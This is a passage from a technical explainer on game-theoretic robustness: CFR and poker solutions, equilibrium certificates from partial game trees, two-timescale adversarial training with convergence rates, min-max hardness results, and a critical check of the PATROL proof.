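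Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing at random, and player 1 holds the queen, has passed and now faces a bet. The deal gives player 1 the queen and player 2 the jack with probability 1/6, and player 2 then bets half the time, which makes 1/12. The king adds another 1/12, for a total weight of 1/6. Folding is worth −1, calling averages 0 and the current policy averages −0.5. The regrets are:

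- calling: 1/6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1/12
- folding: 1/6 × (−1 + 0.5) = −1/12

In the next iteration, the player picks each action with a positive total in proportion to that total, or picks at random if no total is positive. Only calling has a positive total here, so player 1 will always call.

The same update changes the other decisions. In the second iteration, player 1 always bets with the queen straight away, so never reaches this decision. CFR still updates it, because the weight doesn't depend on player 1's own moves. Player 2 now always bets after a pass with the jack or king, so the weight rises to 1/3. Folding is worth 1 less than the current policy of always calling, so its total falls by 1/3 to −5/12.

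CFR outputs the average of each player's policies over all iterations. At each information set, this average weights each iteration's policy by the probability that the player's own moves would have led there. In the example, player 1 reached the decision with probability 0.5 in the first iteration and 0 in the second, so after two iterations the average policy still calls half the time. With these weights, following the average policy is equivalent to drawing one of the T policies at random before the game and using it throughout.

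This equivalence turns low regret into a certificate. Let p̄ and q̄ be the average policies and let u be player 1's average payoff during training. If both players' average regrets are at most e, then:

max_p V(p, q̄) ≤ u + e

min_q V(p̄, q) ≥ u − e

The best policy against q̄ therefore earns player 1 at most 2e more than p̄ earns against its worst opponent. The value v lies between these two payoffs, so p̄ guarantees player 1 at least v − 2e, and q̄ holds player 1 to at most v + 2e. Neither player can gain more than 2e by switching policy, so the two policies form a 2e-equilibrium.

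Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum, over information sets, of the largest positive average regret at each one. This gives a bound on average regret after T iterations:

average regret ≤ Δ × n × √a / √T

Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff, n is the player's number of information sets, and a is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker, where Δ = 4, n = 6 and a = 2, the bound is about 34/√T. It guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.02 after about 11.5 million iterations. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* uses Kuhn poker as its worked example and includes code.

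### Limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises, has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. That was too many for Zinkevich and colleagues to solve directly, so they grouped similar hands into ten classes per betting round, which reduced the game to 57 million information sets. Their policy had an exploitability of 0.0022 bets per hand in the simplified game. This figure doesn't bound the policy's losses in real poker, where an opponent can exploit differences between hands that the policy treats as identical.

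*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) addresses the full game. Even after equivalent situations were merged, such as hands that differ only in their suits, the game had 1.38 × 10^13 information sets. Compression reduced the required storage from 262 terabytes to 10.9.

The computation used a variant called CFR+, which updates the entire tree in every iteration and resets any negative regret total to zero. In the Kuhn example, ordinary CFR would leave folding's total at −5/12, and the total would have to rise by that amount before the player tried folding again. CFR+ would leave it at 0, so the player would start folding as soon as folding proved useful. The run took 68.5 days on 4,800 cores, or 900 core-years, and completed 1,579 iterations.

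The general CFR bound would have been useless at this scale. With trillions of information sets and only 1,579 iterations, it allows an average regret hundreds of billions of times larger than the full range of payoffs. Zinkevich and colleagues derive a tighter bound for poker. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the later paper, bounds the regret of the CFR+ update. But regret bounds apply to average policies, and the team kept the final policy instead because its measured exploitability was lower.

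They therefore certify that policy by calculating a best response to it over the whole game. Averaged over the two seats, the best response gains 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g) above the value of the game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. The calculation also shows that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

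Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because its remaining exploitability is too small for a person to detect. They imagine someone who plays the best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 games an hour. Results have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per game, so after 61 million games the average result has a standard error of about 0.64 mbb/g. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives a threshold of about 1.05 mbb/g, which they round down to 1.

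The threshold makes less sense for automated opponents, which can play far more than 61 million games. After a hundred times that many, the standard error would be 0.064 mbb/g and the loss would be unmistakable. The agent would still have an expected loss of less than one big blind per thousand games, relative to perfect play.

### Certificates from part of the tree

Bowling and colleagues had to visit the whole game tree, both to find their policy and to certify it. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, certify policies after exploring only part of the tree. They treat each unexplored branch as the end of the game and record lower and upper bounds on player 1's payoff there.

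Setting the payoffs in all unexplored branches to their lower bounds and solving the resulting game gives player 1 a policy with a guaranteed payoff, L. The guarantee holds because player 1 cannot do worse than the lower bound in any unexplored branch. Solving the game with the upper bounds instead gives player 2 a policy that limits player 1 to a payoff of at most U. The value of the full game lies between L and U, so the two players' exploitabilities add up to at most U − L. Both players can act arbitrarily in the unexplored branches without weakening the certificate.

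Suppose player 1 can choose between matching pennies, worth 0, and an unexplored branch with payoffs between −1 and −0.2. L and U are both 0, so the certificate is exact without exploring the branch. If the branch's payoffs could be as high as 0.5, U would rise to 0.5 and the certificate would only bound total exploitability at 0.5.

Zhang and Sandholm tighten the certificate by expanding the unexplored branches that play would reach if each player assumed the payoffs most favourable to themselves. They then solve the two games again and repeat. If such play reaches no unexplored branches, L equals U and the certificate is exact. In deterministic games without hidden information, the procedure is equivalent to a form of alpha-beta search.

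The experiments included Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prizes and can use each bid only once. All the certificates were exact:

| Game | Nodes in the full tree | Share explored |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes, all bids visible | 2,006,323 | 1.1% |
| Goofspiel, 6 prizes, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, 5 prizes in random order, hidden bids | 8,530,656 | 21.7% |
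| Leduc poker, 13 card ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% |

For each type of game, the share fell as the game grew. Leduc poker was infinite because players could keep raising forever, so the table counts only nodes with up to 12 consecutive raises. The algorithm never had to search beyond that limit.

A developer can use the same bounds to test an existing agent. The developer fixes the agent's policy, sets every unexplored branch to its lower bound, and computes the opponent's best response in the explored part of the game. The resulting value is a floor on the agent's expected payoff. Computing this response is a one-player problem, but it requires the agent's action probabilities at every explored information set.

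The method also requires payoff bounds that are both known to be correct and informative. Such bounds work well in Goofspiel because each prize awarded narrows the range of possible final scores. In almost any unfinished game of Go, simple bounds cannot rule out a win for either player, so a branch provides little information until a search has proved its result.

The first version also assumed that a program could jump to any position in the game and read off the exact chance probabilities. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, removed both requirements. Their program only plays complete games in a simulator, which must still list the legal actions and supply payoff bounds. It estimates the chance probabilities from the outcomes it sees and widens the payoff bounds at each chance event to allow for sampling error.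 The margin, as a fraction of the range of payoffs that can follow, is:

√[(k log 2 + log(2 t² C)) / (2m)]

Here k is the number of possible outcomes of the chance event, m is how many times the program has observed it, t is the total number of games and C is the number of chance events found so far. The 2 inside the second logarithm is the number of players. For a single three-way deal, the margin is 3.3% of the range after the deal has been observed in 10,000 games and 0.4% after a million.

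All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2/t². In tests on games with 54,421 and 166,366 nodes, the program found useful certificates in fewer plays than the game had nodes. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method can shrink such a certificate faster than √(log t / t), so halving the remaining uncertainty takes a little more than four times as many plays.

Some games have no small certificate. One example is matching pennies repeated for many rounds, where player 2 sees player 1's past choices but player 1 never sees player 2's. Zhang and Sandholm prove that a certificate with a small permitted error ε must contain at least about N^(1−cε) of this game's N nodes, where c is a constant. As ε shrinks, this bound approaches the size of the whole tree. Even where small certificates exist, they may be hard to find. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a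 certificate whose size is within a certain logarithmic factor of the smallest.

### The limits of exact solution

The searches for checkers and Othello each examined thousands of times more positions than the square root of the game's total. Even if a proof for Go needed only the square root of its roughly 10^172 states, it would have to cover about 10^86 positions, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Chess is much smaller, with between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, but Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa considers chess a candidate for the next major solution but thinks it may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

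CFR must store regrets for every information set, and there are too many of these in no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. The strongest programs for that game instead solve a simplified version and re-solve parts of the game during play.

Complexity theory explains why a general algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding who wins from a given position in Go, on a board of arbitrary size and under the basic rule against immediate recapture, is EXPTIME-complete. Any algorithm that handles all such positions must therefore take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the board size. Robson proved the same for checkers in 1984, yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved the standard 8 × 8 game. The theorems describe how difficulty grows with board size and do not show that any particular board is too hard to solve.

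Go on the standard 19 × 19 board is hard to solve because a proof would have to cover so many positions. Certifying an existing Go agent as unbeatable is hard for the same reason, since a proof would have to follow every legal reply to the agent's moves. Learned methods can estimate such an agent's exploitability, but these estimates do not give an upper bound on how much the agent can lose.

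## Learning a robust policy with a convergence rate

For games too large to solve exactly, developers usually train a policy against attackers, but this training rarely comes with a bound. Liu and colleagues prove a convergence rate for one form of adversarial training. In a finite game whose state both players can see, the trained policy approaches the most robust policy that exists, provided the attacker learns much faster than the victim.

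### Why taking turns can fail

If the victim and the attacker in matching pennies take turns switching to a best response, both can alternate between heads and tails forever. Each policy the victim adopts is a best response to the attacker's latest policy, but has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

Smaller updates don't solve the problem. The gradient of the payoff is the direction in which a small change of policy raises the payoff fastest. Suppose both players take small gradient steps of equal size, the victim to raise the payoff and the attacker to lower it. If the victim shows heads 60% of the time, the attacker gradually shifts towards tails. The victim follows, and once it shows heads less than 50% of the time, the attacker shifts back towards heads, so the two policies circle the equilibrium. If both players update simultaneously, the circle widens until the probabilities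 reach 0 or 1, and the victim's exploitability then keeps swinging between 0 and about 1.

Liu and colleagues ran four schemes of this kind on rock-paper-scissors, using either gradient steps or full best responses, with the players updating either in turn or simultaneously. None of them brought the victim's exploitability close to zero. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) recounts that Anne Condon proved in 1990 that turn-based games have a similar problem. If both players best-respond in every round, they can cycle even when they know exactly how good each action is, but they converge if one of them instead uses policy iteration, a standard single-player method of improvement.

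In matching pennies, averaging the policies over a cycle gives the fair coin, and CFR relies on averages too. But averaging the entries of a policy table can fail in a game with several states. Suppose a player must choose the right door in two successive rooms to win 1. If the probabilities of choosing correctly are a and b, the expected payoff is ab. Averaging the tables of a policy that always wins (a = b = 1) and one that always loses (a = b = 0) gives a = b = 0.5, which wins a quarter of games, although the two policies win half on average.

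### A fast attacker and a slow victim

Let J(p, q) be the victim's expected payoff when the victim uses policy p and the attacker's policy q makes each of the opponent's moves with probability ε, the attack budget. With ε = 1, J is the same as V. Liu and colleagues measure robustness by one-sided exploitability, which ignores how exploitable the attacker is:

Expl(p) = −min_q J(p, q)

The most robust policy has the lowest Expl. A policy's exploitability relative to the value of the game is its Expl minus this minimum.

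Ordinary gradient descent on Expl is awkward because Expl has kinks. In matching pennies it equals |2h − 1| for a player who shows heads with probability h, and the kink lies exactly at the fair coin. Algorithm 1 therefore finds the attacker's best response, holds it fixed, and uses the gradient of the payoff against it:

1. Start with a random victim policy p₁.
2. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for t = 1, 2, …, T.
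3. Find q_t, the attacker policy that minimises J(p_t, q).
4. Move the victim one step up the gradient: p_{t+1} = Proj(p_t + η ∇_p J(p_t, q_t)).
5. Output one of the policies p_t, drawn at random with probability proportional to its learning rate η.

Proj replaces the new numbers in each state with the nearest valid probabilities. In matching pennies with η = 0.03, a victim that starts at 60% heads moves to 57%, 54%, 51% and 48%, and then alternates between 51% and 48%. Its exploitability falls from 0.2 to between 0.02 and 0.04. A smaller η would bring exploitability closer to zero but take longer.

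Step 3 is a single-player problem, so a method such as PPO can approximate it. But the attacker then needs a complete training run for every small change to the victim. Algorithm 2 replaces the best response with a larger gradient step:

1. Start with random policies p₁ and q₁, and choose a victim learning rate η_v much smaller than the attacker's η_a.
2. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for t = 1, 2, …, T.
3. Move the attacker down the gradient: q_{t+1} = Proj(q_t − η_a ∇_q J(p_t, q_t)).
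4. Move the victim up the gradient: p_{t+1} = Proj(p_t + η_v ∇_p J(p_t, q_t)).
5. Output a random p_t, as in Algorithm 1.

Under timescale separation, the victim changes so slowly that the attacker stays close to a best response throughout. In matching pennies with small steps, the policies still circle the equilibrium, but the victim's exploitability peaks at about √(η_v/η_a), where η_v and η_a are the victim's and attacker's learning rates. The peak is about 1 when the rates are equal, 0.1 when the attacker's is 100 times higher, and 0.01 when it is 10,000 times higher.

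### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues state the result for both algorithms as Theorem 5.3. For any accuracy δ > 0 and any attack budget, suitable learning rates ensure that after T iterations:

(1/T) Σ_t Expl(p_t) ≤ min_p Expl(p) + δ

T is at most a polynomial in 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ), the numbers of states and actions, and a mismatch coefficient C, which measures how well the starting positions cover the game. For Algorithm 1, the theorem gives a learning rate of order δ and T of order 1/δ². For Algorithm 2, the learning rates are of order δ⁸ for the victim and δ⁴ for the attacker.

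The bound applies to the average over the training run. No policy can fall below the minimum, so at most a tenth of the policies can exceed it by more than 10δ, but the last policy may be one of them. A developer who saves every policy can draw one at random before each game and play it throughout. The expected payoff against any opponent is then at least the average of the policies' worst-case payoffs, even if the opponent has copies of all the saved policies.

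Algorithm 1 also gives a stronger guarantee, because Step 3 computes the worst-case payoff of each p_t. A developer can deploy the policy with the highest worst-case payoff, and that payoff is a certified minimum. Algorithm 2 does not compute best responses, so finding the worst-case payoff of its output takes a separate calculation. Liu and colleagues say that known regularisation techniques would extend their result to the final policy.

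### Gradient dominance and the mismatch coefficient

Gradient methods reliably find the best policy when the payoff is concave, since any point where a concave function has zero slope is a global maximum. The payoff ab in the two-room game is neither concave nor convex. At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero. Increasing b alone doesn't help because the player never reaches the second room, and increasing a alone doesn't help because the player would fail there. A gradient method that starts at this policy therefore stays there, even though it is the worst policy possible.

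Now suppose half of the training games start in the second room. The payoff becomes 0.5ab + 0.5b, which is still neither concave nor convex. But the slope in b is now at least 0.5, so b rises, and a rises once b is above zero. The process can stop only at a = b = 1.

Gradient dominance is the general form of this property. For the attacker, Liu and colleagues prove that:

J(p, q) − min_{q′} J(p, q′) ≤ C/(1 − γ) × max_{q̄} ⟨∇_q J(p, q), q − q̄⟩

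The left side is what the attacker could still gain by switching to a best response. The maximum on the right is the largest gain, to first order, from moving to any other policy. If that maximum is zero, the attacker is already playing a best response. The same holds for the victim with the signs reversed, so when either player's policy is fixed, every local optimum of the other player's problem is global.

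The mismatch coefficient C compares the states where games start with the states that play reaches. Let ρ(s) be the probability that a training game starts in state s, and d(s) the discounted share of time spent there. C is the largest ratio d(s)/ρ(s) possible when one player uses any policy and the other plays a best response to it. If a player has several best responses, C uses the one that gives the smallest ratio. Daskalakis and colleagues, who introduced this version of the coefficient, give a five-state game in which one state needs no starting probability because play reaches it only if both players choose badly.

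Chess and Go always start from the same position, so ρ is zero everywhere else and C is infinite. A developer can make C finite by starting training games from many positions, but the guarantee then applies to the average over those starts. If a tenth of training games begin from the standard opening, the policy's exploitability from that opening can be up to 10δ. Starting uniformly from N states keeps C at or below N, which may still be enormous.

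Gradient dominance in each player's own problem also makes the two-player problem tractable. Suppose training reaches a point where the victim's worst-case payoff has no upward slope. Then no small change to the victim's policy improves its payoff against the attacker's best response or, at a kink, against some mixture of best responses. By gradient dominance, no large change does either. The victim's policy and this attacker policy are therefore best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium, and the victim's policy has the highest possible worst-case payoff.

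To handle the kinks, the proof uses a smoothed version of the worst-case payoff called the Moreau envelope. If φ(p) = min_q J(p, q), the envelope is:

φ_λ(p) = max_{p′} [φ(p′) − ‖p − p′‖² / (2λ)]

In matching pennies, this rounds off the sharp peak at the fair coin. The proof for Algorithm 2 also uses the attacker's gradient dominance to show that the fast attacker does almost as much damage as a best response. Partial control adds no difficulty, because the proof treats the ordinary opponent's share of the moves as part of the game's rules.

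### The conditions of the proof

The theorem needs all of the following:

- The game has finitely many states and actions, and both players see the current state.
- Each policy is a table with a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state.
- Both players use exact gradients. In Algorithm 1, the attacker's best response is also exact.
- The mismatch coefficient is finite.
- The developer accepts a policy drawn from the training run, or checks the chosen policy separately.

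Liu and colleagues say that gradients estimated from sampled games would also work. Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved this for two timescales, in games where the opponent has full control and every step ends the game with at least some probability ζ. Each player estimates its gradient by multiplying a game's total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions it chose. Rare actions make this estimate very noisy, so both players must choose actions at random some of the time.

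In their version, neither player needs to know the rules or observe the other's actions. The players only have to agree beforehand on which of them learns slowly. The guarantee covers only the slow player, so a defender has to take that role.

### Checking the exponents

The rate for Algorithm 1 appears to rest on a mistake in the proof. Liu and colleagues first show that the average squared gradient of the Moreau envelope is at most a constant divided by √T. They then cite a lemma from Daskalakis and colleagues as bounding a policy's excess exploitability by a constant times the squared gradient. But the convergence theorem in that earlier paper uses the gradient's size without squaring it.

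The inequality with the squared gradient fails even in matching pennies. Near 50% heads, the exploitability and the envelope's gradient are both proportional to the distance from 50%, so the squared gradient shrinks faster than the exploitability and no constant can make the inequality hold. Without the square, the average gradient falls only as 1/T^(1/4), and the proof gives 1/δ⁴ iterations with steps of order δ². This matches the rate that Daskalakis and colleagues give for an opponent who always best-responds. Ignoring constants, δ = 0.1 would take 10,000 iterations instead of 100. The faster rate may still be correct, as it is in matching pennies, but it would need another proof.

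For Algorithm 2, the powers of δ agree in the two papers. The number of iterations is of order 1/(δ²η_v), or 1/δ¹⁰. Ignoring all constants:

| Accuracy δ | Victim's step | Attacker's step | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10¹³ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10²⁰ |

With a victim step of 10⁻⁸, moving from 60% heads to 50% in matching pennies takes at least ten million iterations.

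With two actions per player, γ = 0.9 and the best possible mismatch coefficient, C = 1, the known constants shrink the victim's step by a further factor of about 10³⁴. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a step this small would leave a probability of 0.5 unchanged. This estimate corrects an error in the appendix of Liu and colleagues, which inverts the mismatch coefficient and so would allow larger steps in harder games. In the formula of Daskalakis and colleagues, steps shrink as the coefficient grows.

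With sampled gradients, the slow player's step is of order δ^10.5 and the fast player's is of order δ⁶. The number of training games is of order:

A^10.75 S^1.25 C^17.5 / (δ^12.5 ζ^48.5)

A is the larger of the two players' action counts and S is the number of states. For δ = 0.1, the power of δ alone gives about 3 × 10¹² games. A stopping probability of 0.1, which keeps the average game to at most ten steps, multiplies this by 3 × 10⁴⁸. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and think they can almost certainly be improved. The theorem shows that the number of games required is polynomial, but its step sizes are unusable as a training schedule.

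### Kuhn poker and RoboSumo

In Kuhn poker, Liu and colleagues could compute the attacker's best response exactly by searching the game tree. Algorithm 1 converged fastest and reached the lowest exploitability, with the least variation between runs. Algorithm 2 performed nearly as well when the attacker's learning rate was sufficiently higher than the victim's, and did better than training with equal learning rates. The pattern was the same for two ways of estimating the gradient.

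The theorem does not cover these runs, because Kuhn poker has hidden cards and the victim's policy was a neural network with 128 hidden units instead of a table. The exploitability figures are still exact, since tree search calculates them for whatever policy training produces.

RoboSumo is even further from the theorem's conditions, because its states and actions are continuous and both players were neural networks trained with PPO. Liu and colleagues trained each victim for 30 million steps, then trained a new attacker against it for 20 million. The victim from two-timescale training was harder for the new attacker to beat than victims from equal learning rates, self-play or fictitious play, in which each player trains against the average of the opponent's past policies. The learning curve for equal rates also oscillated much more, although the published curves come from a single run.

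They also tested victims whose training assumed the wrong attack budget. The attacker's score below is its win rate plus half its rate of ties, so lower is better for the victim:

| Victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Budget 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

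Underestimating the attacker harmed the victim more than overestimating it. Against an attacker with full control, a victim trained for a budget of 0.3 conceded 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a victim trained for full control. When the attacker's budget was 0.3, training the victim for full control raised the attacker's score only from 0.38 to 0.44.

The score of 0.50 under full control is what one PPO attacker achieved in 20 million steps. It matches what two equally good players with identical robots would each score, but it doesn't show that the defence is perfect, because a better attacker might score higher. The rock-paper-scissors demonstration of Algorithm 1 is the only experiment in the paper that meets the theorem's conditions.

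### Learning from fewer games

A developer who meets those conditions can usually use less demanding methods. If the rules are known and the table fits in memory, one option is Shapley's value iteration, which solves a small matrix game in every state, updates the values, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the maximum error in the values by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 230 sweeps are enough to reduce it tenfold.

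If the rules are unknown, algorithms that explore deliberately need far fewer games than policy gradients. Nash V-learning, which Bai, Jin and Yu introduced in 2020, estimates the value of each state and adds a bonus that is larger for states the players have rarely visited. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of S(A + B)/δ² games times a polynomial in the length of a game, where A and B are the two players' action counts. Daskalakis and colleagues note that this number doesn't depend on the mismatch coefficient. But Nash V-learning's policies depend on the history of the game as well as the current state.

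Tables become impractical when there are too many states to list, so recent theory replaces them with functions that generalise across states. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) also lets the transition probabilities vary within a stated range, so the player must withstand both an opponent and the worst probabilities in that range. The algorithm keeps every candidate value function that fits the data and plans with the most optimistic one. Sometimes it has one side play a response to the other's policy, to reach states that the planned policies would miss.

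Their guarantees are complete for values stored in a table, for values that are linear in a fixed set of features, and for some kernel methods, which extend linear functions to richer ones. For general function classes, the guarantees depend on further assumptions. In the standard case where the rules are fixed, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of games.

Zhou and Wei warn that low regret, as they define it, is not enough to guarantee an approximate equilibrium. Their regret sums the differences between the game's value and the payoff of the policy pair played in each round, so positive and negative differences can cancel. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads has zero total regret if the opponent alternates between heads and tails, but has an exploitability of 1. A defender has to check whether the definition of regret allows the opponent to deviate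 before treating a regret bound as a robustness guarantee.

### The hardness of the general problem

Without a structure like gradient dominance, even a local solution can be hard to compute. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, studied smooth payoff functions that are neither convex nor concave. An approximate local min-max point is a pair of choices where neither player can gain much by slightly changing their own choice. Under suitable tolerances such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game that isn't zero-sum is another of its hardest problems.

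They also proved a limit that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns about the payoff only by querying its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of four quantities: the number of dimensions, the required precision, and two measures of how sharply the payoff can change.

These results allowed one player's choice to restrict the other's. They left open whether ordinary games are hard, since players in those games pick their policies freely. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) also relied on such restrictions, though it showed that they can make even a bilinear payoff hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard without them, even if each player only chooses a list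 of numbers between 0 and 1. A policy table with two actions per state is such a list, so Markov games avoid the hardness because of the form of their payoffs, not because their constraints are simpler.

A neural network can get stuck where a table would not, because it uses the same weights in many states, and a change that improves play in one state can damage it in another. The hardness results rule out a proof that efficient training always works, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm, though they don't imply that any particular network will fail to train. PATROL's convergence claim for neural networks therefore needs its own assumptions.

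Instability is still a practical problem in adversarial training for robot control, where the adversary usually applies disturbances instead of acting as a full opponent. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, attribute the instability partly to the usual practice of freezing each side in turn while the other trains. They average the value estimates of several networks to steady the updates, and report better performance and stability on simulated robots.

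*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) weakens the adversary whenever the robot is close to falling. On a simulated walking task, this gave higher and steadier returns than training with an adversary that ignored the risk of a fall, because the robot spent less time in positions from which it could learn little. Weakening the adversary also removes the main premise of timescale separation, which is that the robot trains against something close to its worst-case opponent.

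## PATROL: equilibrium training with neural networks, and what its proof needs

Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to policies stored as tables, but agents for robot games and StarCraft are neural networks. Guo and colleagues claim a guarantee for neural networks with their method, PATROL, which they describe as the first provable defence against adversarial policies in two-player competitive games. PATROL trains several policies for each player, each against the opponent that currently does it the most damage. In most of their experiments, PATROL's policies were harder for attackers to beat than policies trained by self-play. But the proof has gaps, so the guarantee is not established.

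### Choosing the strongest opponent from a population

Guo and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium because each policy in it guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent. They assume the defender doesn't know the attack in advance and has no access to the game's transition rule, so it learns only from games played.

PATROL adapts a family of optimisation methods for finding equilibria of a payoff function f(x, y). Rather than updating x against the current y, these methods look for a nearby alternative to y that is worse for x, and update x against that. They treat y in the same way. Such methods have convergence proofs for convex-concave games, in which each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own choice. PATROL searches for the harmful alternative in a population of K policies per player:

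1. Start with K random pairs of policies (p_k, q_k).
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every pair, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Find the strongest opponents in the population. For p_k this is q_v, the policy q_j that minimises V(p_k, q_j). For q_k it is p_u, the policy p_j that maximises V(p_j, q_k).
4. Train p_k against q_v for a few iterations of PPO.
5. Train q_k against p_u in the same way.
6. Retrain a neural network that estimates V from the games played.
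7. After the last round, play the two players' policies against each other and output the strongest one for each player.

The opponent's policy stays fixed during steps 4 and 5, so PPO can handle each of them.

Progress can be measured by the gap between the two results in step 3:

E = V(p_u, q_k) − V(p_k, q_v)

If p_u and q_v are best responses among all possible policies, E is the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

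Guo and colleagues argue that the gap keeps shrinking, because p_k improves against q_v and q_k improves against p_u. But q_v and p_u are the old opponents, and the new policies may have different strongest opponents. In the coin game, for example, a player who retrains to beat an opponent who always shows tails may lose more to one who always shows heads. If the population contains both opponents, the gap can grow.

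### The theorem and its error term

Theorem 2 states that if the learning rate is suitably bounded and the estimated value function is smooth and differentiable, the learned pair (p∗, q∗) satisfies, for all p and q:

V(p, q∗) − ε ≤ V(p∗, q∗) ≤ V(p∗, q) + ε

No attacker could then push player 1 more than ε below V(p∗, q∗). The theorem gives no number of rounds after which this holds.

The error ε comes from Lemma 1, which concerns the network that estimates V. If training uses M games, the estimate should be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − α, provided:

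M ≥ (C/ε²) log(2/α)

The constant C depends on the range of rewards. For payoffs between −1 and 1 it is 2, so an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 2,950 games.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, justifies this number for the average result of one pair of policies from one starting state. Guo and colleagues then use the universal approximation theorem to get from this average to the network. The theorem guarantees that some sufficiently large network matches the target as closely as desired, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that network or that a given network is large enough.

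The training targets are also a problem. The printed formula sets the target for step t by averaging later rewards over all M games, although those games will usually be in different states at that step. Averaging separately for each state would not fix the bound in a robot simulator with continuous states, because play almost never returns to exactly the same state and each average would contain a single game.

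A more basic difficulty is that the theorem covers every opponent, while the lemma covers only the two policies that played the games. Even an accurate estimate of the result of p∗ against q∗ does not bound the result of p∗ against an attacker it has not played. Playing more games reduces the error in that estimate but does not bring the pair closer to an equilibrium.

### The step that needs a concave payoff

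To prove convergence with exact values, Guo and colleagues try to show that every update moves the policies closer to an equilibrium (p∗, q∗). They treat a PPO update for player 1 as a gradient step from p to p + ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of V(p, q_v). The squared distance to p∗ is then:

‖p + ηg − p∗‖² = ‖p − p∗‖² + 2η⟨g, p − p∗⟩ + η²‖g‖²

The distance falls if the middle term is sufficiently negative. To bound that term, the proof uses:

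⟨g, p − p∗⟩ ≤ V(p, q_v) − V(p∗, q_v)

This inequality, the matching one for player 2, and the definition of an equilibrium together imply that the sum of the two squared distances falls by at least 2ηE − η²G, where G is the sum of the players' squared gradients. So when E is positive, any learning rate below 2E/G brings the pair closer to equilibrium.

For a concave payoff the inequality is correct, because the graph of a concave function lies below all of its tangents. In matching pennies the payoff is linear in each player's policy, and the two sides are equal. But Guo and colleagues claim the result for payoffs that are neither convex nor concave, and derive the inequality from one about two successive policies:

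⟨g, p_new − p⟩ ≤ V(p_new, q_v) − V(p, q_v)

This means that an update gains at least as much as the gradient predicts. A suitable learning rate might ensure this for a small step, but p∗ can be far from p, where the gradient at p predicts the gain poorly. Replacing p_new with p∗ also gives an inequality in the wrong direction, namely ⟨g, p − p∗⟩ ≥ V(p, q_v) − V(p∗, q_v).

The two-room game, with its payoff of ab and its best policy at a = b = 1, illustrates the difference if the opponent has no influence on the result. At a = b = 0.1, both slopes are 0.1. A gradient step with η = 1 raises both probabilities to 0.2, and the payoff rises by 0.03 when the gradient predicts 0.02, so the inequality for successive policies holds. For the distance to equilibrium, the proof needs:

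0.1 × (0.1 − 1) + 0.1 × (0.1 − 1) ≤ 0.01 − 1

The left side is −0.18 and the right side is −0.99, so this is false. Gradient ascent would still reach the equilibrium from this starting point, so the example shows only that the proof cannot establish this.

The condition on the learning rate is another difficulty because, as printed, it sets a lower limit as well as an upper one. In matching pennies, as the player approaches the fair coin, E shrinks to zero but the gradient against a true best response stays the same size, so the upper limit, 2E/G, also shrinks to zero. The lower limit depends on a quantity that the proof treats as a constant. If that constant is positive, no learning rate satisfies both limits near the equilibrium. In the experiments, Guo and colleagues used fixed learning rates of 0.0001, or 0.00001 for StarCraft II, and an optimiser that rescales each step.

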